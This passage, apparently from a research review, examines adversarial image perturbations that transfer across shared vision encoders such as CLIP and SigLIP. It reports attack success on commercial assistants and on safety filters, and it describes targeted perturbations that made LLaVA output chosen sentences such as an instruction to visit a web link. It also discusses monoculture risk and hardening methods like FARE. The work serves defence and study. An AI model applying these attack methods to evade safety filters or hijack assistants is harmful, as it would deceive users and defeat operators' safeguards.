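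The image-text surrogates worked better than the classifiers, as might be expected for attacks on systems built on CLIP. But they had also trained on LAION's web collections, while the classifiers had trained on ImageNet, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data. Perturbations made on classifiers still did some damage. In Huang and colleagues' tests, universal perturbations that earlier researchers had computed on ordinary image networks reduced the classification performance of the nine CLIP-type encoders by 35 to 51 percent, about as much as a perturbation from one CLIP surrogate did.

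Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, tested transfer in the opposite direction, from CLIP to ordinary classifiers. They used one public CLIP model to make universal perturbations that pushed images into a chosen class, then tried them on 85 classifiers for four image collections. The highest success rate on each collection ranged from 85.1 percent on ImageNet to 99.4 percent on CIFAR-10. They also reported success rates of up to 84 percent on commercial image search engines, including Google and Baidu.

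These maximum rates may not be typical, but they show that a targeted attack with one surrogate can transfer between architectures and training methods. Xu and colleagues randomly rescaled, rotated and shifted the images during the attack so that the perturbation would not depend on details of the surrogate. They also compared the change in an image's embedding with the change in meaning from its original class to the target class. This reduces the influence of the particular photos used to build the perturbation.

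Part of the success may come from the encoders being good at the same task rather than sharing a flaw. Huang and colleagues note that targeted perturbations often contain recognisable features of the target. A perturbation that amounts to a faint picture of a sheep could mislead any encoder sensitive enough to detect sheep.

### Assistants and commercial services

Huang and colleagues also tested four assistants with the perturbation from 64 surrogates. The table shows the percentage of clean performance each assistant lost on COCO captions, OK-VQA and VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photos.

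| Assistant | Image encoder | COCO captions | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1 | 53.7 | 67.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.3 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 29.6 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same type of encoder, but BLIP2 lost more than twice as much on captions and 17 times as much on VizWiz. Image size may explain some of this, because Huang and colleagues enlarged the 224-pixel-wide perturbation to 364 pixels for BLIP2 and 448 for MiniGPT-4, which may have blurred the pattern. Size cannot explain the gap between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA on captions, because both took 224-pixel images. The rest of an assistant therefore affects how much the perturbation damages its answers. Adding surrogates did not always strengthen the attack, since on VizWiz the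 pool of 32 did more damage than the pool of 64 to all four assistants.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, investigated why perturbations often transfer poorly between assistants. A perturbation must disturb the target's encoder as well as the surrogate, and the disturbance must then survive the projection and the language model. The researchers marked the 20 percent of image patches that mattered most to each model. They measured the overlap between two models as the number of patches marked by both, divided by the number marked by either.

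Two random selections of 20 percent would have an overlap of about 0.11, since they would share 4 percent of the patches and together cover 36 percent. The overlap was 0.16 between CLIP-L and SigLIP, 0.10 between a smaller CLIP and SigLIP, and 0.11 between LLaVA and CLIP-L, even though LLaVA uses a CLIP-L encoder. The patches that an encoder emphasises may therefore be largely unrelated to those that affect the assistant's answer, so an attack that concentrates on the emphasised patches can waste much of its budget.

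LLaVA's important patches overlapped more, at 0.22, with the patches that CLIP linked most closely to a caption of the image. Zhang, Bai and colleagues therefore concentrated their perturbation on the patches linked to the caption. With CLIP-L as the only surrogate, they changed the meaning of 55.4 percent of captions from LLaVA, 39.0 percent from Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2 percent from InternVL3. The best earlier attack changed 46.0, 31.4 and 31.6 percent. Some of the gain may come from the perturbation budget, because their method treats 8/255 as an average and lets the important pixels change by more.

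Combining three CLIP surrogates with random changes to the input during the attack produced higher success rates on commercial assistants. A judge model counted the attack as successful on 80.0 percent of captions from GPT-4o, 66.8 percent from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7 percent from the later GPT-5.4. These were untargeted attacks on image descriptions, so they do not show that an attacker could make the assistants describe something specific. The attack used no queries to the commercial models, so their owners could not have detected it by looking for unusual series of requests.

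Targeted attacks on a commercial encoder have had less success. Zhang and colleagues tried theirs on Titan, Amazon's proprietary embedding model. Perturbations made on public surrogates gave 3 percent of photos the attacker's label. Their query-based attack succeeded on 30 percent, and on 42 percent when it started from the transferred perturbations. The test used 50 photos, so the gain from combining them is about six photos and could partly be chance.

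The combined attack took about 18,000 queries per photo, which cost about $1.08 at Amazon's price of $0.00006 per query. The query-based attack alone cost $1.26. A photo service that exposes its encoder only through tags and search results would give an attacker less information than Titan's embeddings did, and it could block a user who submitted thousands of versions of one photo.

### Similar representations and shared weaknesses

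Separately trained encoders may share weaknesses because they learn to represent the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks trained on different data, for different objectives, are converging on one statistical model of reality. It measures agreement between two networks as the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both embedding spaces. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision models when captions were compared with their matching pictures.

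Huh and colleagues suggest two of the reasons why representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves networks with fewer ways to differ. Larger networks can also represent more functions, so they are more likely to find the same best solution. If representations converge for these reasons, and their weaknesses converge too, the large, broadly trained encoders that operators most want to use would also be the least independent of one another.

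Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that embedding length and network depth can inflate similarity scores. Long embeddings score high on some measures even when the networks have nothing in common, and deep networks have more pairs of layers from which researchers can report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling which captions were paired with which images to find the scores that arise by chance, then counting only similarity above that level.

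The correction weakened the trend for measures that compare the whole geometry of two embedding spaces. For one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the measure based on nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly placed the same inputs close together, but the distances between those inputs still differed from one network to another.

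Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation. They model an embedding as

f(x) = A(z ⊙ m) + η

where z is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes the input has, such as "animal" or "outdoors". The vector m gives each attribute a weight, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, A contains a direction in the embedding space for each attribute, and η is noise. Only z is the same for every network. If the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, inputs that share many attributes end up close together in every network. The exact distances still differ, because A, m and η do.

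In this model, A and m depend on the training objective, so networks with the same objective should be more alike. This is consistent with attacks transferring better to CLIP-based systems from image-text surrogates. But it does not prove that similar encoders share vulnerabilities, because the similarity scores measure how networks represent ordinary inputs, and attackers look for unusual ones.

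Whether two encoders share a weakness depends on how they respond to altered inputs, and only experiments with altered inputs can measure that. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero in every natural image. Let one encoder compute f(x) = x₁ and another g(x) = x₁ + 10x₂. They give identical embeddings to all natural images, so any similarity measure computed on those images would give them a perfect score. But if an attacker raises x₂ by 0.1, g's output changes by 1 and f's stays the same, while a change to x₁ affects both outputs equally.

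Shared training data may be a more direct cause of shared weaknesses. Huang and colleagues found that their attack's perturbations contain visible patterns related to the surrogates' training data. For example, encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produced perturbations that resemble such images.

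## One shared failure compared with many separate ones

Suppose 100 companies each run a photo service, and each service has a 1 percent chance per year of a failure in which altered photos get past its safeguards. The expected number of failures per year is 100 × 0.01 = 1 whether or not the services share an encoder, but sharing changes how the failures are distributed. If all the services use one encoder and fail only when it does, there is a 1 percent chance each year that all 100 fail, and otherwise none do. If the failures are independent, at least one service fails in about 63 percent of years, but the probability that all 100 fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰.

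### How harm grows with the number of failures

Which arrangement is worse depends on how the total harm grows with K, the number of services that fail. If harm is proportional to K, sharing costs nothing extra. If harm grows with the square of K, the expected harm is

shared: E[K²] = 0.01 × 100² = 100

independent: E[K²] = Var(K) + (E[K])² = 0.99 + 1 = 1.99

To break even, the shared encoder would have to fail about 50 times less often, or once in about 5,000 years instead of once in 100. If the first failure does all the damage, sharing is safer.

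| Total harm when K services fail | Expected harm, shared encoder | Expected harm, independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 1 |
| K² | 100 | 1.99 |
| 1 if any service fails | 0.01 | 0.63 |

Wrong tags and poor search results mostly fit the first row, because they annoy a service's users about as much whether or not other services fail too. The last row fits a private photo that a filter should have kept from being published. Once one service publishes it, nobody can recall the copies, and 100 independent filters give it 100 chances to get through.

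Harm grows faster than the number of failures when services back one another up or need the same scarce help. Suppose a small group of specialists can repair one service per day. If K services fail at once, they lose 1 + 2 + … + K = K(K + 1)/2 days of service in total, so one failure causes a loss of 1 day and 100 failures cause a loss of 5,050. Replacing an encoder could create such a queue, because each service has to recompute its stored embeddings and retrain its heads. Filters can also back one another up. If one service's filter misses a banned photo, the other services can still stop it from spreading, unless their filters miss it too.

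Real markets fall between the two extremes. Suppose the services form groups, each with its own encoder, and the groups fail independently. With N services in total, nⱼ of them in group j, and failure probability p,

E[K²] = p(1 − p) Σⱼ nⱼ² + (Np)²

If 100 services are split into two groups of 50, with one encoder per group, the expected harm is 50.5. With ten groups of ten, it is 10.9. If half the services share one encoder and the rest each have their own, it is 26.2. Dividing the sum of the squared group sizes by N², where N is the number of services, gives the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration.

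Even services with different encoders may not fail independently, because perturbations can transfer between encoders. If the failures of any two services have a correlation of 0.1, the expected harm is 11.8, about six times what it would be if the services failed independently.

### Sharing a more accurate algorithm

The theory of algorithmic monoculture developed mainly around hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens. In its model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

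The result requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must be better on average than the second candidate in that ranking. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better on average when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever its rival does. Yet the two hires would be better in total if both firms used their own rankings.

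If the algorithm were no more accurate than a firm's own ranking, the firm choosing second would prefer its own, because its own ranking's first choice might still be available, while the shared ranking's first choice would already be taken. As the algorithm improves, it becomes accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with either ranking. If both firms use it at that point, both are worse off than if neither did, because each faces a rival that is better at taking the strongest candidate first. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer it, but their combined result is still lower than if neither used it.

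In a small example, three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. The probability of a ranking is multiplied by q for each pair of candidates in the wrong order, where q is 0.5 for a firm's own ranking and 0.46 for the algorithm's. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 59.8 percent for the algorithm's. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

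| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with 2.236 instead of 2.241. The loss is about a quarter of a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5 percent of the time. The theorem proves that a loss can occur but not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a hiring market where firms use shared advice, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

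Photo services do not compete for a single photo, so this loss does not apply to them. Another common objection to monoculture, that it shuts some people out everywhere, applies more directly. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute it for hiring. They argue that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. A candidate whom one firm ranks second may be the next firm's first choice. But they accept that the argument fails if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Photo filters work that way because they have no quota. If a shared encoder gives someone's harmless photos misleading embeddings, every service that uses it may block those photos.

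Hedden and Raghavan also discuss the objection that a single algorithm gives everyone "one big target". In an earlier model they draw on, gaming a test raises only that test's score, while real improvement raises every score by a smaller amount. Gaming therefore has the greatest advantage when there is only one test. An adversarial perturbation counts as gaming here because it changes the embedding but not what the photo shows. They reply that someone facing many algorithms can still choose one and game it. This applies to an attacker who needs only one service to accept a photo, but not to one who wants every service to accept it.

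### Joint failures in ordinary use

Other researchers have measured how often systems fail the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, define outcome homogenisation as the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person, divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently:

H = P(all k systems fail) / (P(system 1 fails) × … × P(system k fails))

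If H is 1, joint failures are as common as they would be if the services failed independently. For two services that each fail 1 percent of the time and always fail together, H is 0.01/0.0001 = 100.

Two services with a high H can still fail together less often than two independent services. Two services that each fail on 1 percent of inputs, with H = 20, both fail on 0.2 percent, while two independent services that each fail on 5 percent both fail on 0.25 percent. H can also exceed 1 when two systems share no components, because some inputs are harder for both. If two unrelated systems each fail on 1 percent of easy inputs and 19 percent of hard ones, and half the inputs are hard, H is 1.81.

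Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared training data by training classifiers for several prediction tasks on German loan records and US census data. The classifiers either all learned from the same records or each learned from separate records drawn from the same source. Error rates were almost identical in both cases, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that the classifiers trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often.

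Bommasani and colleagues used photos of celebrities to train models to detect earrings and necklaces in three ways: from scratch, by fitting a linear classifier on frozen CLIP, and by fine-tuning CLIP. The models trained from scratch had the highest H, followed by those on frozen CLIP and then the fine-tuned ones. The researchers had expected the models on frozen CLIP to fail together most often and those trained from scratch to do so least often. They suggest that the models trained from scratch learned quirks of the celebrity photos, and that CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid this. In tests on text, classifiers on a frozen language model also had a higher H than fine-tuned ones. Freezing a shared encoder seems to increase joint failures compared with fine-tuning it, but these experiments do not show that sharing an encoder is worse than training separate models on the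 same small dataset.

Commercial AI systems also tend to fail on the same inputs. *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a study of nine commercial models for text, images and speech on 11 datasets. In every group of models, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When a provider improved its model, the change mostly helped people whom other models already served well. The researchers did not know what data or underlying models the providers used, so they could not tell how much of the pattern came from shared components and how much from difficult inputs.

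The largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics screened for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The system resembles heads on a frozen encoder. Applicants play a set of online games, and for each position one of 555 classifiers uses the resulting measurements to decide whether to recommend the applicant. Many positions share a classifier, and 42 classifiers serve positions at more than one employer. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's measurements for further applications within 330 days.

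Ten percent of the people who applied to four positions received a negative recommendation for all four. If each application had independently had the average 41.8 percent chance of a negative recommendation, about 3 percent of these people would have received four. A more careful baseline using each position's own rate also predicted fewer such cases than the researchers observed. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received negative recommendations for all ten.

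Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment matched the prediction for independent decisions, and they take this as evidence that the excess at pymetrics comes from the shared vendor. The comparison is weakened because the invented résumés were about equally appealing by design. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would do badly everywhere even if every employer used a different system.

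The heads at pymetrics still differed considerably. When the researchers ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of the company's models, each applicant received a positive recommendation from at least 52. Different heads can therefore protect people from being rejected everywhere, as long as the heads' measurements are genuine.

### What an attacker changes

These studies concern unplanned errors. An attacker searches for inputs that cause errors, so the 1 percent failure rate in the calculation above may depend on whether the services share an encoder. Suppose it costs an attacker c to find a way to mislead an encoder, and misleading each service is worth g to the attacker. If the encoders are separate and an attack on one does not work on another, attacking a service is profitable only if g > c. If 100 services share an encoder, attacking it is profitable if 100g > c. A service too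 small to interest an attacker by itself can become a target because larger services use the same encoder.

Sharing an encoder thus increases both the chance of a failure and the number of services that fail. Attack transfer narrows the gap between shared and separate encoders, because an attacker who can mislead many encoders with one perturbation does not have to spend c on each.

Attackers can also choose when failures happen. If two services each fail for one week at a random time in the same year, the chance that the two weeks overlap is about 4 percent. But an attacker can save altered photos and upload them to every service on the same day, such as the day before an election. An attacker can still do this when the services use separate encoders by preparing photos for each one in advance, but it takes more work.

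An attack can also remove the protection that different heads provided at pymetrics, because an embedding that matches a harmless photo's embedding misleads every head.

### Which encoders systems use

How much these risks matter depends on how many services use each encoder, which download counts roughly indicate. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, the 200 most downloaded models are 0.01 percent of all models but account for 49.6 percent of downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026). One of the 200 is OpenAI's large CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14. A Hugging Face listing showed 28.8 million downloads for it, compared with 2.4 million for a version adapted to fashion and 0.4 million for a large CLIP-type encoder from the LAION project. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 2.1 percent of the site's downloads to the OpenAI encoder.

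Some operators share a whole safety filter. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the most downloaded of about two million models on Hugging Face was a detector of sexual images. Download counts do not show how many services use a model, because one automated system can download the same files thousands of times.

Google's SigLIP 2 seems to be the most common vision encoder among assistants. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, report that most multimodal models use a pretrained encoder and describe SigLIP 2 as commonly used. According to *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), both Gemma and Qwen use its vision encoders, though the developers of recent Qwen models train the encoder further. Developers have many alternatives. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* ranked 70 encoders, and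 SigLIP 2 took the first nine places. If developers all choose from the top of such rankings, they will tend to converge on one family.

Several developers have built their own encoders instead. *From Charts to Code* (2025) lists MoonViT as the encoder in the assistant Kimi-VL and InternViT as the encoder in several versions of InternVL. Of the three assistants in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.2 uses a CLIP-type encoder, LLaVA-OneVision uses SigLIP and InternVL3 uses InternViT. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) announced new in-house encoders for images and sound. Newer assistants therefore use a wider range of encoders than the early ones, most of which used OpenAI's CLIP.

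Embedding services, which supply vectors for search and similar tasks, also come from several companies. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) lists Google, Amazon and ByteDance as offering their models only through paid access, and Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA as releasing the weights. Customers of a paid service also share an encoder, but an attacker cannot download it. Xie's own models build on Qwen3.5, a general model that can process images, so their shared component is a whole multimodal model rather than a separate image encoder.

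A model that processes pixels directly has no separate encoder to attack. Brown and colleagues cite several such models, including ones from Google and Thinking Machines Lab. But when they trained models with and without encoders from scratch on equal computing budgets, the encoder-free ones were worse at answering questions about images at every size tested, even with a larger language model to make up for the missing encoder.

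Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, expect the gap between encoder-free models and models with encoders to close. At the largest scale they tested, encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much computing to reach the same error on image data. Extending the trend, they predict that the two kinds of model will perform equally well at around 10²² operations, about a thousandth of what developers use for a recent flagship model. Brown and colleagues still found a gap at up to 2.9 × 10²² operations, which counts against the prediction. But they trained on image captions, and Chen and colleagues expect encoder-free models to catch up much later on captions than on diagrams or charts.

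Brown and colleagues also found that an encoder trained from scratch together with the language model did as well as a pretrained one for the same total computing budget. Large developers may therefore replace public encoders with their own. Smaller operators who build on a released model will still share whatever image-processing parts it contains.

### Recorded incidents

None of the studies cited so far describes a real incident in which one altered input misled several deployed systems. The closest evidence comes from tests in *Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025), where images made to attack one assistant also worked on nine others, some of them commercial, 44.3 percent of the time. The paper calls this a "monoculture risk".

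Attackers may have had easier methods, such as rewording a request or opening new accounts. But the absence of recorded incidents is weak evidence that none has happened, because the encoder and its heads keep running normally when they process an altered photo, and each company sees only its own errors. Bommasani and colleagues could detect the pattern in hiring because one vendor kept records for 156 employers. To detect a shared encoder failure, someone would have to compare errors across services in the same way.

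## What sharing buys, and hardening one encoder for all

Developers accept these risks because sharing an encoder saves them a great deal of money and work. It also lets them reduce the risks by improving one encoder, which can protect every head at once.

### What sharing saves

Sharing an encoder saves the most computation in training. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP's training ran through its 400 million images 32 times, which amounts to processing 12.8 billion images. A photo service that trained an encoder on this scale for each of its five heads would process 64 billion. Sharing also saves computation on every upload, because the encoder runs once instead of five times. The heads add little computation. The large version of CLIP has 304 million weights, while the 11 safety classifiers that Qu and colleagues trained on CLIP embeddings have about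 3.3 million in total.

A good encoder also lets developers build useful heads with few or no labelled examples. Schlarmann and colleagues tested CLIP as a zero-shot classifier on 13 image collections besides ImageNet. Its accuracy averaged 73.1 percent, including 95.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 93.2 percent on photos of cat and dog breeds. It scored 52.0 percent when sorting microscope images of tissue into two groups, barely better than chance. The benefit therefore depends on whether the encoder's training covered the subject.

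One encoder can serve quite different tasks. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) tested simple linear heads on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions or labels and kept frozen. The heads classified 98 percent of CIFAR-10 photos correctly, reached an average overlap of 0.83 with the true regions in one segmentation test, and estimated distances in indoor scenes with a typical error of 0.46 metres. The CIFAR-10 classifier needs only about 7,700 weights.

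Heads on one encoder also tend to give consistent results for the same photo. In a joint embedding space, the word "fireworks" can serve as a tag, a search query and a filter rule, so the operator can add a category to all three by writing it once. Distances in the space also match people's sense of similarity fairly well. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with people who had judged which of two images was more like a third. The large version of CLIP matched their choices 81.7 percent of the time, although it had no training on such judgments.

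Finally, a shared encoder gives the operator one component to test and repair. If the photo service had five encoders with the same weakness, it would need five repairs.

### What it costs to change the encoder

Repairing the encoder once doesn't always repair the whole system, because a new encoder usually produces embeddings that the old heads can't use. CLIP's loss depends only on the similarities between embeddings. If R is a rotation, then

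(Rq) · (Rk) = q · k

so rotating every image and text embedding by R leaves the loss unchanged. Two training runs on the same data can therefore end with spaces that are rotated relative to each other. A classifier or search index built for one of them gives meaningless results with embeddings from the other.

A service that switches to such an encoder has to recompute every stored embedding. If one graphics processor can embed 1,000 photos per second, it needs about 12 days to embed a billion photos. The new index takes up about 3 terabytes if each vector has 768 numbers of 32 bits. A large service can handle that, but it must also have kept the original photos, and it must run both encoders and both indexes until the new index is complete.

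The service also has to update the heads by retraining its classifiers, resetting its filter thresholds and retraining at least the assistant's projection. Tabbara and colleagues ran into this problem with robots when adjusting the encoder for the safety filter made the existing dynamics model useless. When many organisations have built on one public encoder, some may keep the vulnerable version to avoid this work.

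### How FARE hardens an encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues designed a method called FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) to avoid most of this work. It trains a copy f of the original encoder f₀ to minimise

L(f, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

averaged over many photos x. For each photo, the training first searches, in ten small steps, for the perturbation δ that moves f's embedding furthest from the one that the original encoder gives the clean photo. It then adjusts f's weights to reduce that distance. The original encoder stays fixed as the reference, and the method needs no labels, captions or text encoder.

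The loss also keeps the embeddings of clean photos in place. Since δ = 0 is one of the allowed perturbations, a small loss means that f(x) is close to f₀(x), and the existing heads should continue to work. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that for any text embedding t,

|cos(f(x), t) − cos(f₀(x), t)| ≤ 2 ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / ‖f₀(x)‖

For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away from it, no tag's score can change by more than 0.1.

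The same loss limits what an attacker can do. If both f(x) and f(x + δ) lie within √L of f₀(x), they lie within 2√L of each other. Nern and colleagues proved that a linear head keeps its decision whenever this distance is small compared with its margin. In practice the loss never reaches zero, and the ten-step search may miss the worst perturbation, so FARE offers no guarantee for any particular photo.

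FARE takes much less compute than CLIP's original training. Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. In each epoch, every image took ten passes to search for an attack and one to update the encoder. The total is about 28 million passes, or 0.2 percent of the 12.8 billion in CLIP's training.

An earlier method, TeCoA, hardens the encoder with labelled images. If t_k is the text embedding of category k and y is the correct category, it minimises

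max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log [ exp(cos(f(x + δ), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(f(x + δ), t_k)) ]

This teaches the encoder to keep altered photos in the right ImageNet category, but the loss doesn't protect distinctions that ImageNet's categories leave out. The loss uses cosine similarity, so training can also change the lengths of embeddings arbitrarily, which can harm assistants that use the unscaled vectors.

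With a training budget of 2/255, TeCoA raised CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9 to 80.2 percent but lowered its average clean accuracy on 13 other datasets from 73.1 to 60.0 percent. FARE scored 74.2 percent on ImageNet and averaged 67.0 percent on the other datasets.

### Hardened encoders in assistants

Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B with hardened versions and left the rest of the assistant unchanged. They then attacked each version, using full knowledge of the system and the correct answers. The table gives caption scores (CIDEr) on COCO and accuracy on VQAv2 questions.

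| Encoder (training budget) | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

Even the best hardened encoder lost more than half its caption score under attack, but it stopped attackers from choosing what the assistant would say. The researchers tried to make LLaVA produce six sentences, such as an instruction to visit a web link, using 25 images and up to 10,000 steps for each. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 cases with plain CLIP and in none with FARE trained at that budget.

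In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) argued that two passes through ImageNet are too few to make an encoder robust. They used an image encoder with about a billion weights that its developers had trained against perturbations, first on a huge web collection and then on ImageNet. Its embeddings don't match CLIP's, so the researchers had to train LLaVA's projection and language model to work with it. Under 4/255 perturbations, the resulting assistant scored 76.6 on COCO captions, compared with 35.1 for the one with FARE. Under 128/255 perturbations designed to draw out toxic text, it gave 137 toxic answers to 1,200 prompts, compared with 299 for FARE and 503 for plain CLIP.

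This came with lower clean scores for the assistant, especially on questions about text in images. Its accuracy on TextVQA was 24.3 percent, against 33.4 with FARE and 44.1 with plain CLIP. The comparison also mixes several causes, because the new encoder is more than three times as large as CLIP's and the language model could adapt to it.

A later study by the same lead author, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), removes the difference in size by training LLaVA around an encoder with the same architecture as CLIP's. The encoder's developers had trained it against perturbations, using web images and their captions. The table shows averages over two captioning tests and four question-answering tests, with the researchers' strongest attack at 8/255.

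| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Encoder trained against perturbations on web data | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

The new encoder beat FARE on both clean and altered images, which suggests that much of the loss in clean performance comes from the hardening method. Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's weaker results to the requirement that it stay close to CLIP's original embeddings. That may be right, but the new encoder was also trained on far more altered images, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

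They also found that training the rest of the assistant on altered images did not make up for a weak encoder. With plain CLIP, this training lowered the caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under the strongest attack at zero. With the robust encoder, it raised the score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 for captions and from 25.9 to 30.2 for questions. When they let the robust encoder change during this training, the caption score under attack fell to 35.1. The encoder therefore has to be robust from the start, and training it further can reduce that robustness.

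An operator thus has to choose between FARE, which can replace CLIP without changes to the heads, and the stronger encoder, which requires new embeddings and a newly trained assistant.

Even switching to FARE does not fix an existing search index. Photos that attackers altered before the switch keep their misleading embeddings until the service recomputes them.

### Filters, search and text

Hardening also helps safety filters. Croce and colleagues built a detector that recognises unsafe images by comparing their embeddings with those of other images, then altered unsafe images by up to 8/255 to make the detector classify them as safe. With a FARE-hardened CLIP encoder, the detector was right on 75 percent of the altered images, while the other systems they tested were right on fewer than 40 percent. On unaltered images, the hardened version came close to plain CLIP, which scored above 90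 percent.

Hardening improved the encoder on one kind of task even without an attack. After FARE, the large CLIP encoder's agreement with people's similarity judgments rose from 81.7 to 87.2 percent, and a smaller one's rose from 85.1 to 91.1 percent. A service that uses embeddings mainly to find similar photos may therefore lose nothing by switching to the hardened encoder.

Attackers can also target a joint embedding space through text. An attacker who can't alter a photo may be able to alter a search query or a prompt. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applied FARE's objective to CLIP's text encoder, using one-character changes instead of pixel changes. For each sentence, the training method tries a blank space at 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the embedding most. It then tries 50 random characters there and trains on the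 worst one.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of each combination of plain and hardened encoders on ImageNet photos altered by up to 2/255 and on news stories with one character changed, which the text encoder had to sort by topic.

| Hardened encoder | Photos, clean | Photos, attacked | News, clean | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Image only | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
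| Text only | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Hardening one of CLIP's encoders did almost nothing to protect the other. Hardening both also helped with search. When an attacker changed two characters in a query, plain CLIP ranked the right photo first 30.7 percent of the time, down from 49.1, while the hardened pair did so 40.2 percent of the time, down from 48.7. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test attacks that alter a photo and a text together.

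### Where hardening falls short

Hardening lowers clean accuracy more on some kinds of images than on others. FARE training at 4/255 lowered CLIP's average accuracy on the 13 image collections from 73.1 to 61.1 percent. Accuracy fell from 62.6 to 18.3 percent on satellite photos and from 79.2 to 58.1 percent on flowers. One hardened encoder for everyone would therefore reduce accuracy most for users whose images differ from ImageNet's.

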